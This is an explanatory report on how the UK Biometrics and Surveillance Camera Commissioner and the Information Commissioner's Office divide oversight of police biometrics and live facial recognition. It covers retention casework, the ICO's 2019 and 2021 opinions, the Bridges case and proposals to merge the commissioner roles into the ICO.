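# The UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Information Commissioner's Office: where their remits overlap

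## What each office does and where the remits meet

In the United Kingdom, two public offices oversee most of what the police do with surveillance cameras and biometrics, the physical traits such as fingerprints, DNA and faces that identify a person. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner holds two posts that Parliament created in the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law against public bodies and private companies. Both oversee part of the police's use of facial recognition. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the government announced that a new independent body will consolidate and expand the existing oversight roles. Creating that body requires an Act of Parliament, and the existing arrangement stands until one passes.

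Neighbourhood Watch, the crime-prevention charity, lists three forms of facial recognition used by police: retrospective, operator-initiated and live. In retrospective use, an officer searches a database with a stored picture, such as a CCTV still. In operator-initiated use, the officer photographs a particular person and searches with that picture. In live facial recognition (LFR), a camera films everyone who passes, and software converts each face into a string of numbers and compares it with a watchlist of images of people who are wanted or listed for other reasons. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The software rejects nearly all the faces, but it has to measure them first, so data protection law covers passers-by as well as the people on the watchlist.

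Different people held the two 2012 Act posts until March 2021, when the Home Secretary appointed Fraser Sampson to both. Parliament did not merge the posts. In *DCMS consultation* (2021), his response as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner to government proposals on data reform, Sampson pointed out that the roles remained "legally discrete". Different people can still hold them. Francesca Whitelaw held only the biometrics post, from July to October 2025, before William Webster took on both.

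### The Biometrics Commissioner

The Biometrics Commissioner, formally the Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material, spends much of the job deciding whether police may keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who have not been convicted. The Commissioner decides each case under criteria set by statute, a role lawyers call quasi-judicial.

Some of these people are national security cases, and many of those cases begin at a port. Under Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000, an officer may examine any traveller, without suspicion, to determine whether they appear to be a terrorist, and may take fingerprints and DNA. According to *Data* (2021), by Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the police may keep the material for six months if the traveller has no previous convictions. They must then destroy it unless a chief officer makes a national security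 determination, a decision to keep an unconvicted person's biometrics on national security grounds. A determination can last up to five years (previously two), and a chief officer can renew it.

The Biometrics Commissioner reviews determinations after the police make them. Within 28 days, the chief officer must send the Biometrics Commissioner a copy of the determination and the reasons for it, along with any further documents the Biometrics Commissioner requires. The Biometrics Commissioner reads the file, including the intelligence, and may approve the determination or go back to the police with questions. Under section 20 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, the Biometrics Commissioner may order the material destroyed if keeping it is not necessary and the police have no other lawful basis for holding it. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reads the section as requiring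 the Biometrics Commissioner to consider every case personally, without delegating to staff. The subject takes no part in the process, and the police do not reveal that the determination exists, so the Biometrics Commissioner is the only outsider who can object.

In 2018 and 2019 the Biometrics Commissioner reviewed more than 800 determinations, asked for more information in 10% of them and ordered destruction in 2%, according to Sampson's 2021 response. *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* (Whitelaw, 2026) shows 927 determinations supported and three destruction orders between January 2021 and March 2022. Between July and October 2025 Whitelaw ordered deletion in four of 136 cases, about 3%. A low rate could mean that chief officers prepare their cases well or that reviewers defer to them, and the totals alone don't show which. Chief officers themselves turned down 35 cases in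 the fifteen months to March 2025, and made 651 determinations.

The more mundane weakness is that the system depends on one person being in post, and the post was vacant from August 2024 until July 2025. Police may lawfully keep the material while a determination awaits review. Whitelaw found about 550 determinations waiting on arrival, and by the end of October 2025 the backlog had grown to 677, even though Whitelaw had reviewed 136.

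The other casework concerns ordinary crime. When police arrest someone for a "qualifying offence" (broadly, serious violence, sexual offences, robbery or burglary) and a charge follows but no conviction, they may keep the fingerprints and DNA profile for three years. If no charge follows, they need the Biometrics Commissioner's consent. The procedure is in section 63G of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, and it runs as follows:

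1. The force puts a marker on the arrested person's record on the Police National Computer. Without it, the computer deletes the fingerprints and DNA profile 14 days after the police decide to take no further action.
2. The chief officer applies in writing. The application must rest either on the alleged victim (under 18, a vulnerable adult, or someone associated with the arrested person, such as a partner) or on a need to keep the material to prevent or detect crime.
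3. The police notify the arrested person, who has 28 days to make representations.
4. The Biometrics Commissioner considers any representations and consents if keeping the material is "appropriate".
5. With consent, the police may keep it for three years from the date they took it. A District Judge can add up to two more. After a refusal, the force must remove the marker, which triggers deletion.

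Here the decision comes before the three-year retention, and the subject normally knows about it, though police can ask to withhold sensitive details such as a frightened witness's statement. Few people use the right to reply; Whitelaw counted 16 sets of representations against 288 applications between January 2024 and March 2025. Of the 1,408 applications that forces made from 2013 to the end of 2024, the Biometrics Commissioner approved 993 and refused 208, forces withdrew 100, and 107 were still undecided. While the commissioner's post is empty, the police benefit here too, because the marker blocks deletion until someone decides.

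Besides handling casework, the Biometrics Commissioner reviews how police keep and use DNA and fingerprints, visits forces and reports to Parliament. The statutory list of material does not include photographs of faces. In 2015 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended extending the remit to cover, "at a minimum, the police use and retention of facial images", but this has not happened. Tony Eastaugh, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner in 2023 and 2024, wrote in the *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2024) that custody photographs were "not strictly a biometric for which I am required to provide oversight". He was still concerned about them because forces were keeping pictures of people they had arrested and never charged, and might be using them for facial recognition.

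In 2012 the High Court found the police policy on retaining custody images unlawful and told the police to revise it within months, not years. Nine years later Sampson, as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, reported that most forces could not say how many of these images they held. The explanation given was that their databases had been built with no means of deleting images. A national police programme is now working on the retention and deletion of custody images.

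### The Surveillance Camera Commissioner

Section 34 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* gives the Surveillance Camera Commissioner three functions: encouraging compliance with the Surveillance Camera Code, reviewing how it operates and advising on it. The Code is the Home Secretary's code of practice on overt surveillance cameras in public places, where "overt" means that the surveillance does not need authority under the legislation on covert investigation. The first version dates from 2013, and the government revised it after the Court of Appeal's ruling in the *Bridges* case on live facial recognition in South Wales. In 2024, Eastaugh described the revised Code as the only statutory guidance on facial recognition.

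Section 33 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* requires a "relevant authority" to "have regard to" the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. The authority must take the Code into account and have a reason for departing from it, but does not have to follow it. Relevant authorities include local councils, police and crime commissioners and the chief officers of police forces in England and Wales, and the Home Secretary can add others by order. Breaking the Code does not by itself make anyone liable in civil or criminal proceedings, but a court can admit the Code in evidence and take into account a relevant authority's failure to have regard to it.

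Shops and other private operators have no duty under the Code, but the commissioner can still approach them. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's blog post *Disclosure* (2018) complained that some commentators had missed the commissioner's statutory function of encouraging every operator of surveillance cameras to comply. Some large companies, including Marks & Spencer, have adopted the Code's standards voluntarily.

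The commissioner can only encourage compliance, as the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *About us* describes the post as having "no enforcement or inspection powers". Sampson explained in 2021 that this meant the commissioner could not inspect or audit a camera system or fine its operator. The commissioner has instead used guidance, certification schemes (now closed) and surveys. Sampson's surveys found that police forces and councils often did not know what surveillance technology they owned or what it could do, but the office cannot readily check the answers it receives. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster repeated a request for oversight with powers of audit, inspection and compliance.

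### The ICO

The ICO already has powers of that kind, but they cover organisations' processing of personal data, whatever the technology. Fingerprints and recognisable faces on recordings are both personal data. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and is legally responsible for the processing.

The rules that apply depend on the controller and its purpose. A shop or a council running cameras for general purposes comes under the UK GDPR, the British version of the European Union's data protection regulation, and Part 2 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Police forces processing data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime come under Part 3. Both regimes give extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. To process such data, a shop needs a lawful basis and must meet one of a short list of special conditions. Police who lack the person's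 consent may process it only if this is strictly necessary for a law enforcement purpose and meets a further condition in the Act, and they must have a written policy covering it. Both regimes require the controller to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), an account of the risks and safeguards, before it starts high-risk processing. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the controller must consult the ICO before starting.

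The ICO can investigate in response to a complaint or on its own initiative. It can issue an information notice, which compels an organisation to answer questions, or an assessment notice, which compels it to submit to an audit. Since February 2026 it has also been able to make a controller commission a report from a third party (Digital Policy Alert, *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner*, 2026). If the ICO finds a breach, it can issue an enforcement notice ordering the controller to change the processing or stop it. It can also impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. It can fine police forces as well as companies. Controllers can appeal to a tribunal.

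The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 abolished the office of Information Commissioner, which gave all the regulator's powers to one person, and replaced it with a corporate body called the Information Commission, which most people still know as the ICO. The change took effect on 30 September 2026. *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, describes a board of executive and non-executive members who take decisions collectively. Paul Arnold leads the Commission as interim chief executive, and the government was still recruiting a chair at the changeover. The Commission keeps the Commissioner's role and powers, and older laws that mention the Information Commissioner now refer to the Commission.

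| | Biometrics Commissioner | Surveillance Camera Commissioner | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, section 20 | Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, section 34 | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Function | Decides retention cases; reviews police use of DNA and fingerprints | Promotes, reviews and advises on the Surveillance Camera Code | Regulates the processing of personal data |
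| Strongest power | Ordering destruction, or refusing consent to retention | Advice | Orders to stop processing, and fines |
| Compulsory inspection | No general power, but police must supply documents on national security determinations | None | Yes |
| Territory | UK for national security determinations; England and Wales for people arrested but not charged | England and Wales | UK |
| Who has duties | Police and other bodies that make determinations or hold the material | Police and local authorities; private operators only by choice | Almost any organisation that handles personal data |
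| Facial images | Outside the remit | Only as part of a camera system | Covered as personal data |

### A worked example

In this hypothetical case, a police force in England plans a day of live facial recognition on a high street, with a watchlist made from custody photographs. A shop on the same street runs its own facial recognition to spot people it suspects of theft. That day, the police system flags a man. Officers arrest him on suspicion of robbery and take his fingerprints, a DNA sample and a photograph at the station, but they never charge him.

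While a police force is planning to use live facial recognition (LFR), two offices can advise it on many of the same questions. The ICO can comment on the data protection impact assessment and on strict necessity. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner can comment on whether the plan follows the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which also covers watchlists and where to deploy. This is the clearest duplication in the system, and Eastaugh, as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, conceded that parts of the Code cross over with data protection or "arguably duplicate" it. No law requires a licence for LFR, so the chief officer, rather than either office, decides whether the operation goes ahead.

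Once the cameras are running, only the ICO can punish a breach, by ordering the force to stop or fining it. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner might observe the operation if invited, as Webster has done at recent deployments, and could tell the force that it was ignoring the Code, but no sanction would follow. A passer-by who wanted to challenge the whole operation on human rights grounds would have to go to court, where the Code could serve as evidence.

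The shop is a controller under the UK GDPR, so the ICO can advise it, audit it, order it to stop and fine it. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner can invite the shop to adopt the Code, but the shop can decline. The Biometrics Commissioner has no authority over the shop. If the shop passes a suspect's picture to the police, the ICO has jurisdiction over both the sharing and the police's use of the picture. The shop must justify sharing it under the UK GDPR, and the force must justify using it under Part 3. The Code applies automatically only to the force, even if both cameras cover the same stretch of pavement.

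When the police drop a robbery case, the suspect's fingerprints and DNA profile are due for deletion in 14 days. To keep them, the force must apply to the Biometrics Commissioner, who alone decides. The suspect is notified and has 28 days to reply. If the force keeps the prints after a refusal, or leaves a marker on the computer without ever applying (Eastaugh's staff found forces doing this), the Commissioner can ask for a correction but cannot fine anyone. The ICO could fine the force, because holding the prints without a lawful basis also breaches data protection law. The remits meet here without much duplication, since the ICO can penalise unlawful processing but does not decide applications to keep prints.

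The photograph has no such procedure, although officers took it at the same station from the same uncharged man and it is the item they can most easily use in another LFR operation. No 14-day deletion applies to it, the force needs nobody's consent to keep it, and the Biometrics Commissioner cannot order its destruction. The man can ask the force to erase it and complain to the ICO if the force refuses, but he has to know that the force still holds it. He also has to start the process himself, whereas the force would have had to make the case for keeping his fingerprints. Meanwhile, the force may add the photograph to its next watchlist if it can show that doing so is strictly necessary.

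## The ICO's 2019 and 2021 opinions on live facial recognition

The ICO has issued two formal opinions on live facial recognition, one in October 2019 on police use and one in June 2021 on use by other organisations. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the Information Commissioner issue opinions to Parliament, the government, other bodies and the public on any issue of personal data protection, on request or unprompted. In an opinion, the ICO explains how it interprets the Act and how it may enforce it. An opinion creates no new duties, and the ICO can change its mind. A police force that disagrees can argue for its own interpretation in court, and the judges may agree. Forces still have reason to take an opinion seriously, because the ICO can enforce the Act against them.

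### The 2019 opinion on police use

The first opinion resulted from an investigation the ICO opened in May 2018 into trials by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. By the time the ICO reported, the Metropolitan Police had run ten trials and South Wales Police had deployed LFR more than 50 times. ICO staff watched four of these deployments (ICO, 2019).

| Date | Place | People on watchlist | Alerts | Arrests |
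|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2018 | Westfield shopping centre, London | 306 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 December 2018 | Westminster | 2,226 | 5 | 2 |
| 31 January 2019 | Romford high street | 2,500 | 10 | 2 |
| 23 February 2019 | Cardiff city centre | 830 | 12 | 3 |

The ICO also commissioned a survey of 2,202 adults, of whom 82% found police use of LFR acceptable. Sixty per cent accepted scanning everyone in a crowd even to find one person. A separate survey in London found that 57% of respondents supported its use, but 63% of black respondents and 56% of Asian respondents opposed it. The ICO thought public attitudes were relevant because the police must show a substantial public interest in using LFR, although it accepted that the courts ultimately decide what counts as one.

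The ICO would normally have ended such an investigation with recommendations to the two forces. Because its advice applied to any force considering LFR, it instead published an opinion, *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2019), on 31 October 2019. The opinion starts with passers-by, because the software makes a biometric template of every face in view. The ICO concluded that this is "sensitive processing", the Act's term for (among other things) using biometric data to identify someone. This applies even if a face matches nobody and the system deletes the template at once.

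The Act allows the police to carry out sensitive processing with a person's consent, but the ICO thought it highly unlikely that people in a public place could validly give it. Consent has to be specific, informed and freely given, and the person has to show it by a statement or a clear action. Without consent, a force has to satisfy several requirements before it uses live facial recognition.

Police use of live facial recognition needs a legal basis. The ICO accepted that the police have a common law power to prevent and detect crime, and that the Police and Criminal Evidence Act may provide a basis for compiling watchlists. The law must also be clear enough for people to foresee that the police might scan their faces, and to understand why. The ICO thought the existing mixture of statutes, common law and codes could be clearer.

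The processing must also be strictly necessary, which the ICO called "a high bar". A force has to explain why less intrusive methods would not be enough and why it expects LFR to work. To show effectiveness, the ICO wanted evidence of a benefit to the public, such as finding a serious offender who is then convicted, rather than arrest counts alone. It also wanted a baseline figure for false matches that the force could show it would keep to.

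The force must have a DPIA, which the ICO expects it to complete or update before every deployment. It must also have a policy document that explains how it complies with the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

The ICO said that police may well meet the strict necessity test if they use LFR for a limited time in a particular area to look for a known terrorist suspect or violent criminal, based on specific intelligence. They are much less likely to meet it if they scan thousands of people to find "a few minor suspects". The ICO saw a considerable difference between tackling serious violence and looking for known shoplifters, though it acknowledged that some minor offences are part of organised crime. It did not list which offences were serious enough or set a maximum watchlist size. A force planning another deployment like the one in Romford, with 2,500 names on the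 watchlist and a busy high street, could use the opinion to work out what it had to justify, but could not tell whether its justification would be accepted.

Each picture on a watchlist must meet the same strict necessity test. The ICO expects forces to keep lists small, to use only accurate and verifiable images that they hold lawfully, and not to reuse the images for other purposes such as profiling. Large lists of people the police have no reason to expect nearby raise doubts about compliance, as do social media pictures of uncertain origin. The ICO had "significant concerns" about custody photographs that forces should already have deleted. It was filling a gap in oversight, because custody photographs are outside the Biometrics Commissioner's remit.

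In 2019 the ICO also expected forces to reach inconsistent judgements about necessity as more of them adopted LFR. It therefore called on the government to issue a binding statutory code on police use of LFR and other biometric technology, building on the Surveillance Camera Code. It said the government should lead the work because this was "not just an issue about data protection". The ICO proposed to contribute alongside the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the Biometrics Commissioner and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance. It did not ask to take over the other commissioners' work on facial recognition.

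The ICO called the Surveillance Camera Commissioner "responsible for the regulation of surveillance cameras", although the post has no enforcement powers. The Commissioner used similar language in a statement on the 2020 appeal ruling in *Bridges*, welcoming the judges' recognition of "my statutory role in the regulation of surveillance cameras" (Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2020). The description is fair if regulation includes promoting good practice, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the Commissioner can make someone comply.

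### The *Bridges* case

The ICO wrote its first opinion while a lawsuit over live facial recognition was under way. Edward Bridges had challenged South Wales Police over two deployments in Cardiff, one on a shopping street in December 2017 and one at a protest in March 2018. The force could not check whether its cameras had recorded him, but accepted for the purposes of the case that they had. Bridges relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any state interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which means, among other things, that published rules must limit officials' discretion.

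In the Bridges case, the Information Commissioner supported Bridges's argument that the legal framework was inadequate. But the Surveillance Camera Commissioner submitted that the Code provided a "full system approach" to regulating cameras, although he had elsewhere described the legislation on police facial recognition as not wholly satisfactory.

In September 2019, a Divisional Court, a panel of High Court judges, ruled for the police in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, but agreed with the ICO that live facial recognition involves sensitive processing of every face scanned. South Wales Police had argued that it was trying to identify only the people on its watchlist. The judges replied that the software can compare two templates only if each one uniquely identifies a person, so processing a passer-by's template is also sensitive.

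They disagreed with the ICO on three points:

- **Rules in law.** The ICO argued that the law should specify the purposes for which police could use LFR and the categories of people they could put on a watchlist. The Divisional Court thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to go into such detail. Data protection law, the Surveillance Camera Code and the force's own policies were enough when taken together.
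- **Independent authorisation.** The ICO wanted someone independent to authorise both the use of LFR and the choice of people for the watchlist. The judges did not require this, and pointed out that the police were using the cameras openly, unlike in the covert surveillance cases where courts had asked for prior approval.
- **Strict necessity.** The ICO thought the force had not adequately explained why it had ruled out less intrusive methods or chosen those locations. The judges found both deployments strictly necessary. The police had used LFR openly, for a limited time and in a limited area, to look for particular people, and had wrongly arrested nobody.

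The ICO published its opinion eight weeks later. It accepted the judgment but denied that the ruling was a "blanket authorisation" for LFR. It also urged police to go beyond the standards the judges had set, though its opinion could not overrule the court.

Bridges appealed and largely won in August 2020, when the Court of Appeal's order, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), allowed three of his five grounds. The judges explained in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that the framework left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. One force document let officers list "persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. On location, the force had little more than a description of the kinds of event where it had already tried the system.

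This was closer to the ICO's position, but the judges did not adopt its reasoning. They declined to consider its written arguments on section 35 of the Data Protection Act, which contains the strict necessity test, because these went beyond the grounds of appeal. They also did not insist on legislation, accepting that a force's published policies could supply the missing rules. The ICO's barrister had relied on a European ruling that required review by a court or an independent body before officials could access people's communications data. The Court of Appeal distinguished that case, partly because it concerned covert surveillance.

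The force lost on two other grounds. Its DPIA was defective because it assumed that the deployments complied with Article 8. The force had also not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had shown that it was, but equality law required the force to make reasonable enquiries.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges regarded the effect on him as negligible, and said that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. In its opinion, by contrast, the ICO weighs the intrusion on thousands of people against the value of catching a few suspects. A force defending a large deployment could quote the judgment against the ICO, but this would not be decisive. The court had already decided the case on other grounds, and it accepted that counting everyone affected might be right in a challenge to a general policy, whereas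 Bridges had challenged two particular deployments.

The ruling also placed more emphasis on the Surveillance Camera Code. All sides agreed that the Code covered LFR, but the version then in force gave only general guidance on facial recognition, for instance that its use should be justified and proportionate and that a human should be involved before any adverse decision. Neither the Code nor the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's guidance to police set requirements for who could go on a watchlist or where police could deploy LFR. The Court of Appeal suggested that the Home Secretary could amend the Code to make local policies more consistent, and the government later revised it.

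The Code can help make police use of LFR lawful under Article 8, even though its commissioner cannot enforce it. It also now covers matters that the ICO examines when assessing strict necessity, so the two offices came to advise on the same watchlists. The ICO (2020) welcomed the judgment as a useful step towards a clear legal framework.

### The 2021 opinion on use outside policing

The ICO published its second opinion, *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places*, on 18 June 2021. It covers LFR in shops, stations, leisure venues, streets and other public places, except for law enforcement under Part 3 of the Act. Its evidence comes from 14 actual or planned uses. The ICO had completed investigations into six and assessed DPIAs from industry for nine, with one case in both groups. Eleven of the 14 involved surveillance, usually to prevent crime or spot particular people,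 and another was for advertising.

Some proposals never went ahead, while other systems ran for months or years. The ICO estimated that the live systems had processed the biometric data of perhaps millions of people. It often found that organisations had given too little thought to whether they needed LFR, and in every investigation it found problems with what they told the public. All six organisations it investigated stopped using LFR. The ICO gave them advice and closed the cases with no further action. This suggests that an investigation can end a deployment without a formal order, but these cases produced no penalty and no ruling on the ICO's interpretation.

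The ICO concluded that there is "a high bar" for the automatic, indiscriminate collection of biometric data in public places. The statutory wording is less demanding for a shop than for the police, who must show that the processing is strictly necessary. A shop must show that it is reasonably necessary, meaning that it must be more than desirable but need not be indispensable. A shop fails this test if it could reasonably achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way, and saving money or improving efficiency is not enough to pass. It must also show that its purpose is important enough to justify scanning everyone who comes in.

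Consent is no easier to obtain from customers than from people in the street, and the ICO rejected the idea that customers consent by walking through the door. Eight of the 14 organisations relied instead on "legitimate interests", a lawful basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people they scan. Processing biometric data also requires a special condition, and substantial public interest was the only one the ICO had seen anyone claim.

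Private watchlists worried the ICO partly because companies can pool them. Someone whom one shop suspects can then set off alerts at other companies that use the same service. Police sometimes contribute pictures as well, and in one case a force had supplied more than fifty, of missing people and of people it publicly wanted for suspected offences. For such arrangements, the ICO set out the following expectations:

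- The organisation and the police must establish who is the controller. If the police direct a company to use its system to find someone, the police may become the controller and the company a processor working on their behalf. Part 3 and the 2019 opinion then apply.
- They must set out their relationship in a contract or agreement that limits further use of the data.
- The organisation should share only what the police need, question requests that are unclear and keep a record of what it discloses.
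- If it receives pictures from the police, it must keep them secure, restrict access to them and hold them no longer than necessary.
- The public must be able to find out who is processing their data and why.

The ICO was also sceptical of watchlists of people suspected of minor offences, as it had been of similar police watchlists. This matters for shops, because a watchlist for catching shoplifters may include few other people.

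A shop that runs live facial recognition for itself answers only to the ICO, because the Surveillance Camera Code is voluntary for private operators. A council that installs the same system in a shopping street may answer to the ICO under the same data protection rules, and must also have regard to the Code. It could therefore receive advice from both offices about its watchlist, its signs and how long it keeps images.

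In section 5.3 of its 2021 opinion, which lists its next steps, the ICO promised continued engagement with "other regulators" but did not name the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The equivalent list in 2019 named both of the earlier commissioners. The omission is only weak evidence of a change in attitude, because the 2021 opinion is largely about private companies.

### How far the opinions still guide the ICO

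The tests in the 2019 opinion come from the Data Protection Act, so police still have to meet them. But the opinion predates the appeal in *Bridges*, so a force that relied on it alone would miss the court's requirement for clear rules about who goes on a watchlist and where the cameras go. The ICO has never got the binding code it asked for, although legislation the government announced in 2026 could change that.

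The ICO has recently moved from explaining the law to auditing police forces. In August 2025 the ICO (2025) repeated that data protection law requires any use of facial recognition to be "lawful, fair and proportionate". A week later the ICO (2025) announced the results of an audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that this was the ICO's first formal audit of a UK force's use of the technology, nearly six years after the 2019 opinion. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) records that the forces consented to the audit and agreed its scope in advance.

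The auditors reported a "high level of assurance" that the two forces had procedures that delivered compliance. They also found faults, and Nation.Cymru quoted their criticism of how South Wales Police documented its retention periods for LFR data. The audit was a good result for South Wales Police, which had lost *Bridges*, but good procedures do not prove that each deployment was strictly necessary. Outsiders cannot easily check the details, because the ICO refused a request for the full report (ICO, *IC-418086-K1W9*, 2025).

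The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, published in March 2026, reported that Essex Police had paused LFR before the ICO audited the force, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. In its 2019 opinion, the ICO had told forces to address both risks in their DPIAs. The auditors looked at retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police because the force was not using LFR at the time.

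The ICO audited five police forces, found compliance inconsistent and called for "significant improvements", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. It recommended that forces across England and Wales use the findings to improve senior oversight, staff training and record keeping. These recommendations continue the 2019 opinion's requirement that forces document and justify what they do. The audits do not test the 2021 opinion, since all five concerned the police.

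The auditors also found better compliance in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches. The Act applies to both, but the two opinions deal only with live facial recognition and give forces no specific guidance on retrospective searches.

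## Arguments for and against moving the commissioner's functions into the ICO

In early 2020 the government explored giving both commissioner posts to one person inside the ICO. Tony Porter was then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and Paul Wiles the Biometrics Commissioner. Porter wrote in a February blog post, *A Farewell* (2020), that he had "no clarity" about his role after March, although the Home Office had assured him that it had plans. According to Sampson's 2021 response as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the ICO plan was well advanced by the time Porter and Wiles found out about it. Porter wrote a letter of concern in April, and Wiles wrote directly to the Information Commissioner in May. Both were troubled by the lack of transparency. It is unclear how far the plan got. Sampson found no record of a definite decision, yet in a footnote he wrote as though the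 government had settled on the transfer in 2020 and the ICO had agreed to it.

In July 2020 the Home Office instead announced a joint post outside the ICO. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner* (2020) records that Porter and Wiles disliked that too. Wiles expected the new commissioner to face "a huge task", and Porter pointed out that he and Wiles each already worked three days a week. The job advertisement justified the joint post by the growing overlap of issues around police facial recognition, but Porter said that 95% of his work had nothing to do with it. The workload objection is weaker against a move into the ICO, which has far more staff, unless the law requires one person to do the work.

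### The 2021 proposal

The government returned to the idea on 10 September 2021 in *Data: a new direction*, a consultation by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on reforming data protection law. The proposal took up two paragraphs in section 5.8, at the end of the 146-page document, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO sees loss of biometrics, surveillance review roles as funding opportunity*. The government asked for views on simplifying the oversight of police use of biometrics and overt surveillance (question 5.8.1), and asked how far people agreed that the functions of both commissioners "should be absorbed under a single oversight function exercised by the ICO" (question 5.8.2).

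Sampson had been Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for six months when he heard privately about the consultation. The Home Office had closed a separate consultation on the Surveillance Camera Code two days before this one opened, and nobody had told him that another was coming. In *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics* (2021), he complained that the government had offered no alternative to the ICO and had left the move out of its published analysis of expected impacts. Ministers assured him that they had not made up their minds.

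A proposal can be good even if the consultation on it was badly run. But the wording of question 5.8.2 was more than a procedural flaw, because people had to give one answer about two posts that do very different work.

### The case for absorption

The government said that absorption should give organisations and the public "a single route for advice, guidance and redress". Sampson's response, although hostile, supplies much of the rest of the argument:

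1. One office for advice, guidance and redress would serve the police, councils and the public better than several.
2. The ICO can order a camera operator to change its practices and can fine it, while the Surveillance Camera Commissioner can do neither.
3. The ICO covers the whole UK, while the Code applies only in England and Wales.
4. The Code largely elaborates general data protection guidance for one kind of technology.
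5. The ICO should therefore take over both posts.

Sampson accepted much of this. He called the Code "a gloss on the broader data protection guidance and advice" and agreed that moving it to the ICO would reduce overlap and the number of statutory documents. He also agreed that combining the functions would bring "simplification and powers of enforcement". Porter had drawn the same contrast with the ICO in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Surveillance and Convid 19* (2020).

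These premises have little bearing on the retention casework, though. The Biometrics Commissioner can already order the police to destroy material, already covers the whole UK in national security cases, and does not apply the Code. A simpler complaints route would not help people whose fingerprints the police keep under a national security determination, because they don't know the determination exists. The argument for moving both posts therefore supports moving the camera role but gives little reason to move the biometrics role.

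Even for cameras, absorption would improve enforcement only slightly. The ICO can already fine a council whose cameras break data protection law, and absorption would neither increase the fine nor make the Code binding. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) explains that regulators usually can't enforce a code directly and have to rely on the legislation behind it. The legislation behind the Code creates only a duty to have regard to it. However, absorption would allow the office that advises a council about its cameras to punish it for breaking data protection law, so the council might take the advice more seriously.

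Sampson doubted that the ICO would use its powers. He cited a finding by IPVM, a publication on the video surveillance industry, that the ICO had issued no surveillance fines in the GDPR's first three years, 2018 to 2021. Most other national data regulators had issued none either, and only Spain's had issued more than seven. The finding suggests that camera operators had little reason to fear a fine from the ICO, but it doesn't show how many of them deserved one, or that the ICO took no action. The six organisations it investigated for its 2021 opinion all stopped using LFR without a fine, and in 2022 it issued an enforcement notice against Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet. The finding is a reason to doubt that absorption would bring tougher enforcement, but not a reason to prefer the existing commissioner, who cannot fine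 anyone.

### The ICO's position

In its *Response to DCMS consultation "Data: a new direction"*, published in October 2021, the ICO said that the commissioners' work was closely aligned with its own and that it was open to taking it on "subject to appropriate funding". In another passage, which Biometric Update quotes, it left the decision to Parliament and the government but thought that the change could give the police more regulatory certainty. It also warned that the extra proactive duties proposed across the consultation could strain its capacity, and asked for a more detailed assessment of the costs.

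Neither passage mentions the retention cases. The ICO said it was waiting for details of how a transfer would work. It did not discuss who in the organisation would read intelligence files and decide whether the police must destroy someone's DNA profile.

When the Scottish Government consulted in 2018 on creating a separate biometrics commissioner, the ICO appeared to support the idea and did not suggest doing the job itself. Brian Plastow, who holds the Scottish post, says in *Commissioner reiterates concerns about Data Protection and Digital Information No 2 Bill* that the ICO took this position because police use of biometrics raises questions beyond data protection. His post gave him an interest in the matter, but if he is right, the ICO was prepared in 2021 to take on a kind of oversight that it had recently thought worth keeping separate.

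### Deciding retention cases

Sampson's main objection was that the Biometrics Commissioner is not a regulator. A regulator supervises many organisations and can choose which problems to pursue, whereas the Biometrics Commissioner must decide every case the police submit. Defenders of the merger can reply that the ICO also decides individual cases, such as disputes over freedom of information requests, and that a regulator can also have a quasi-judicial function.

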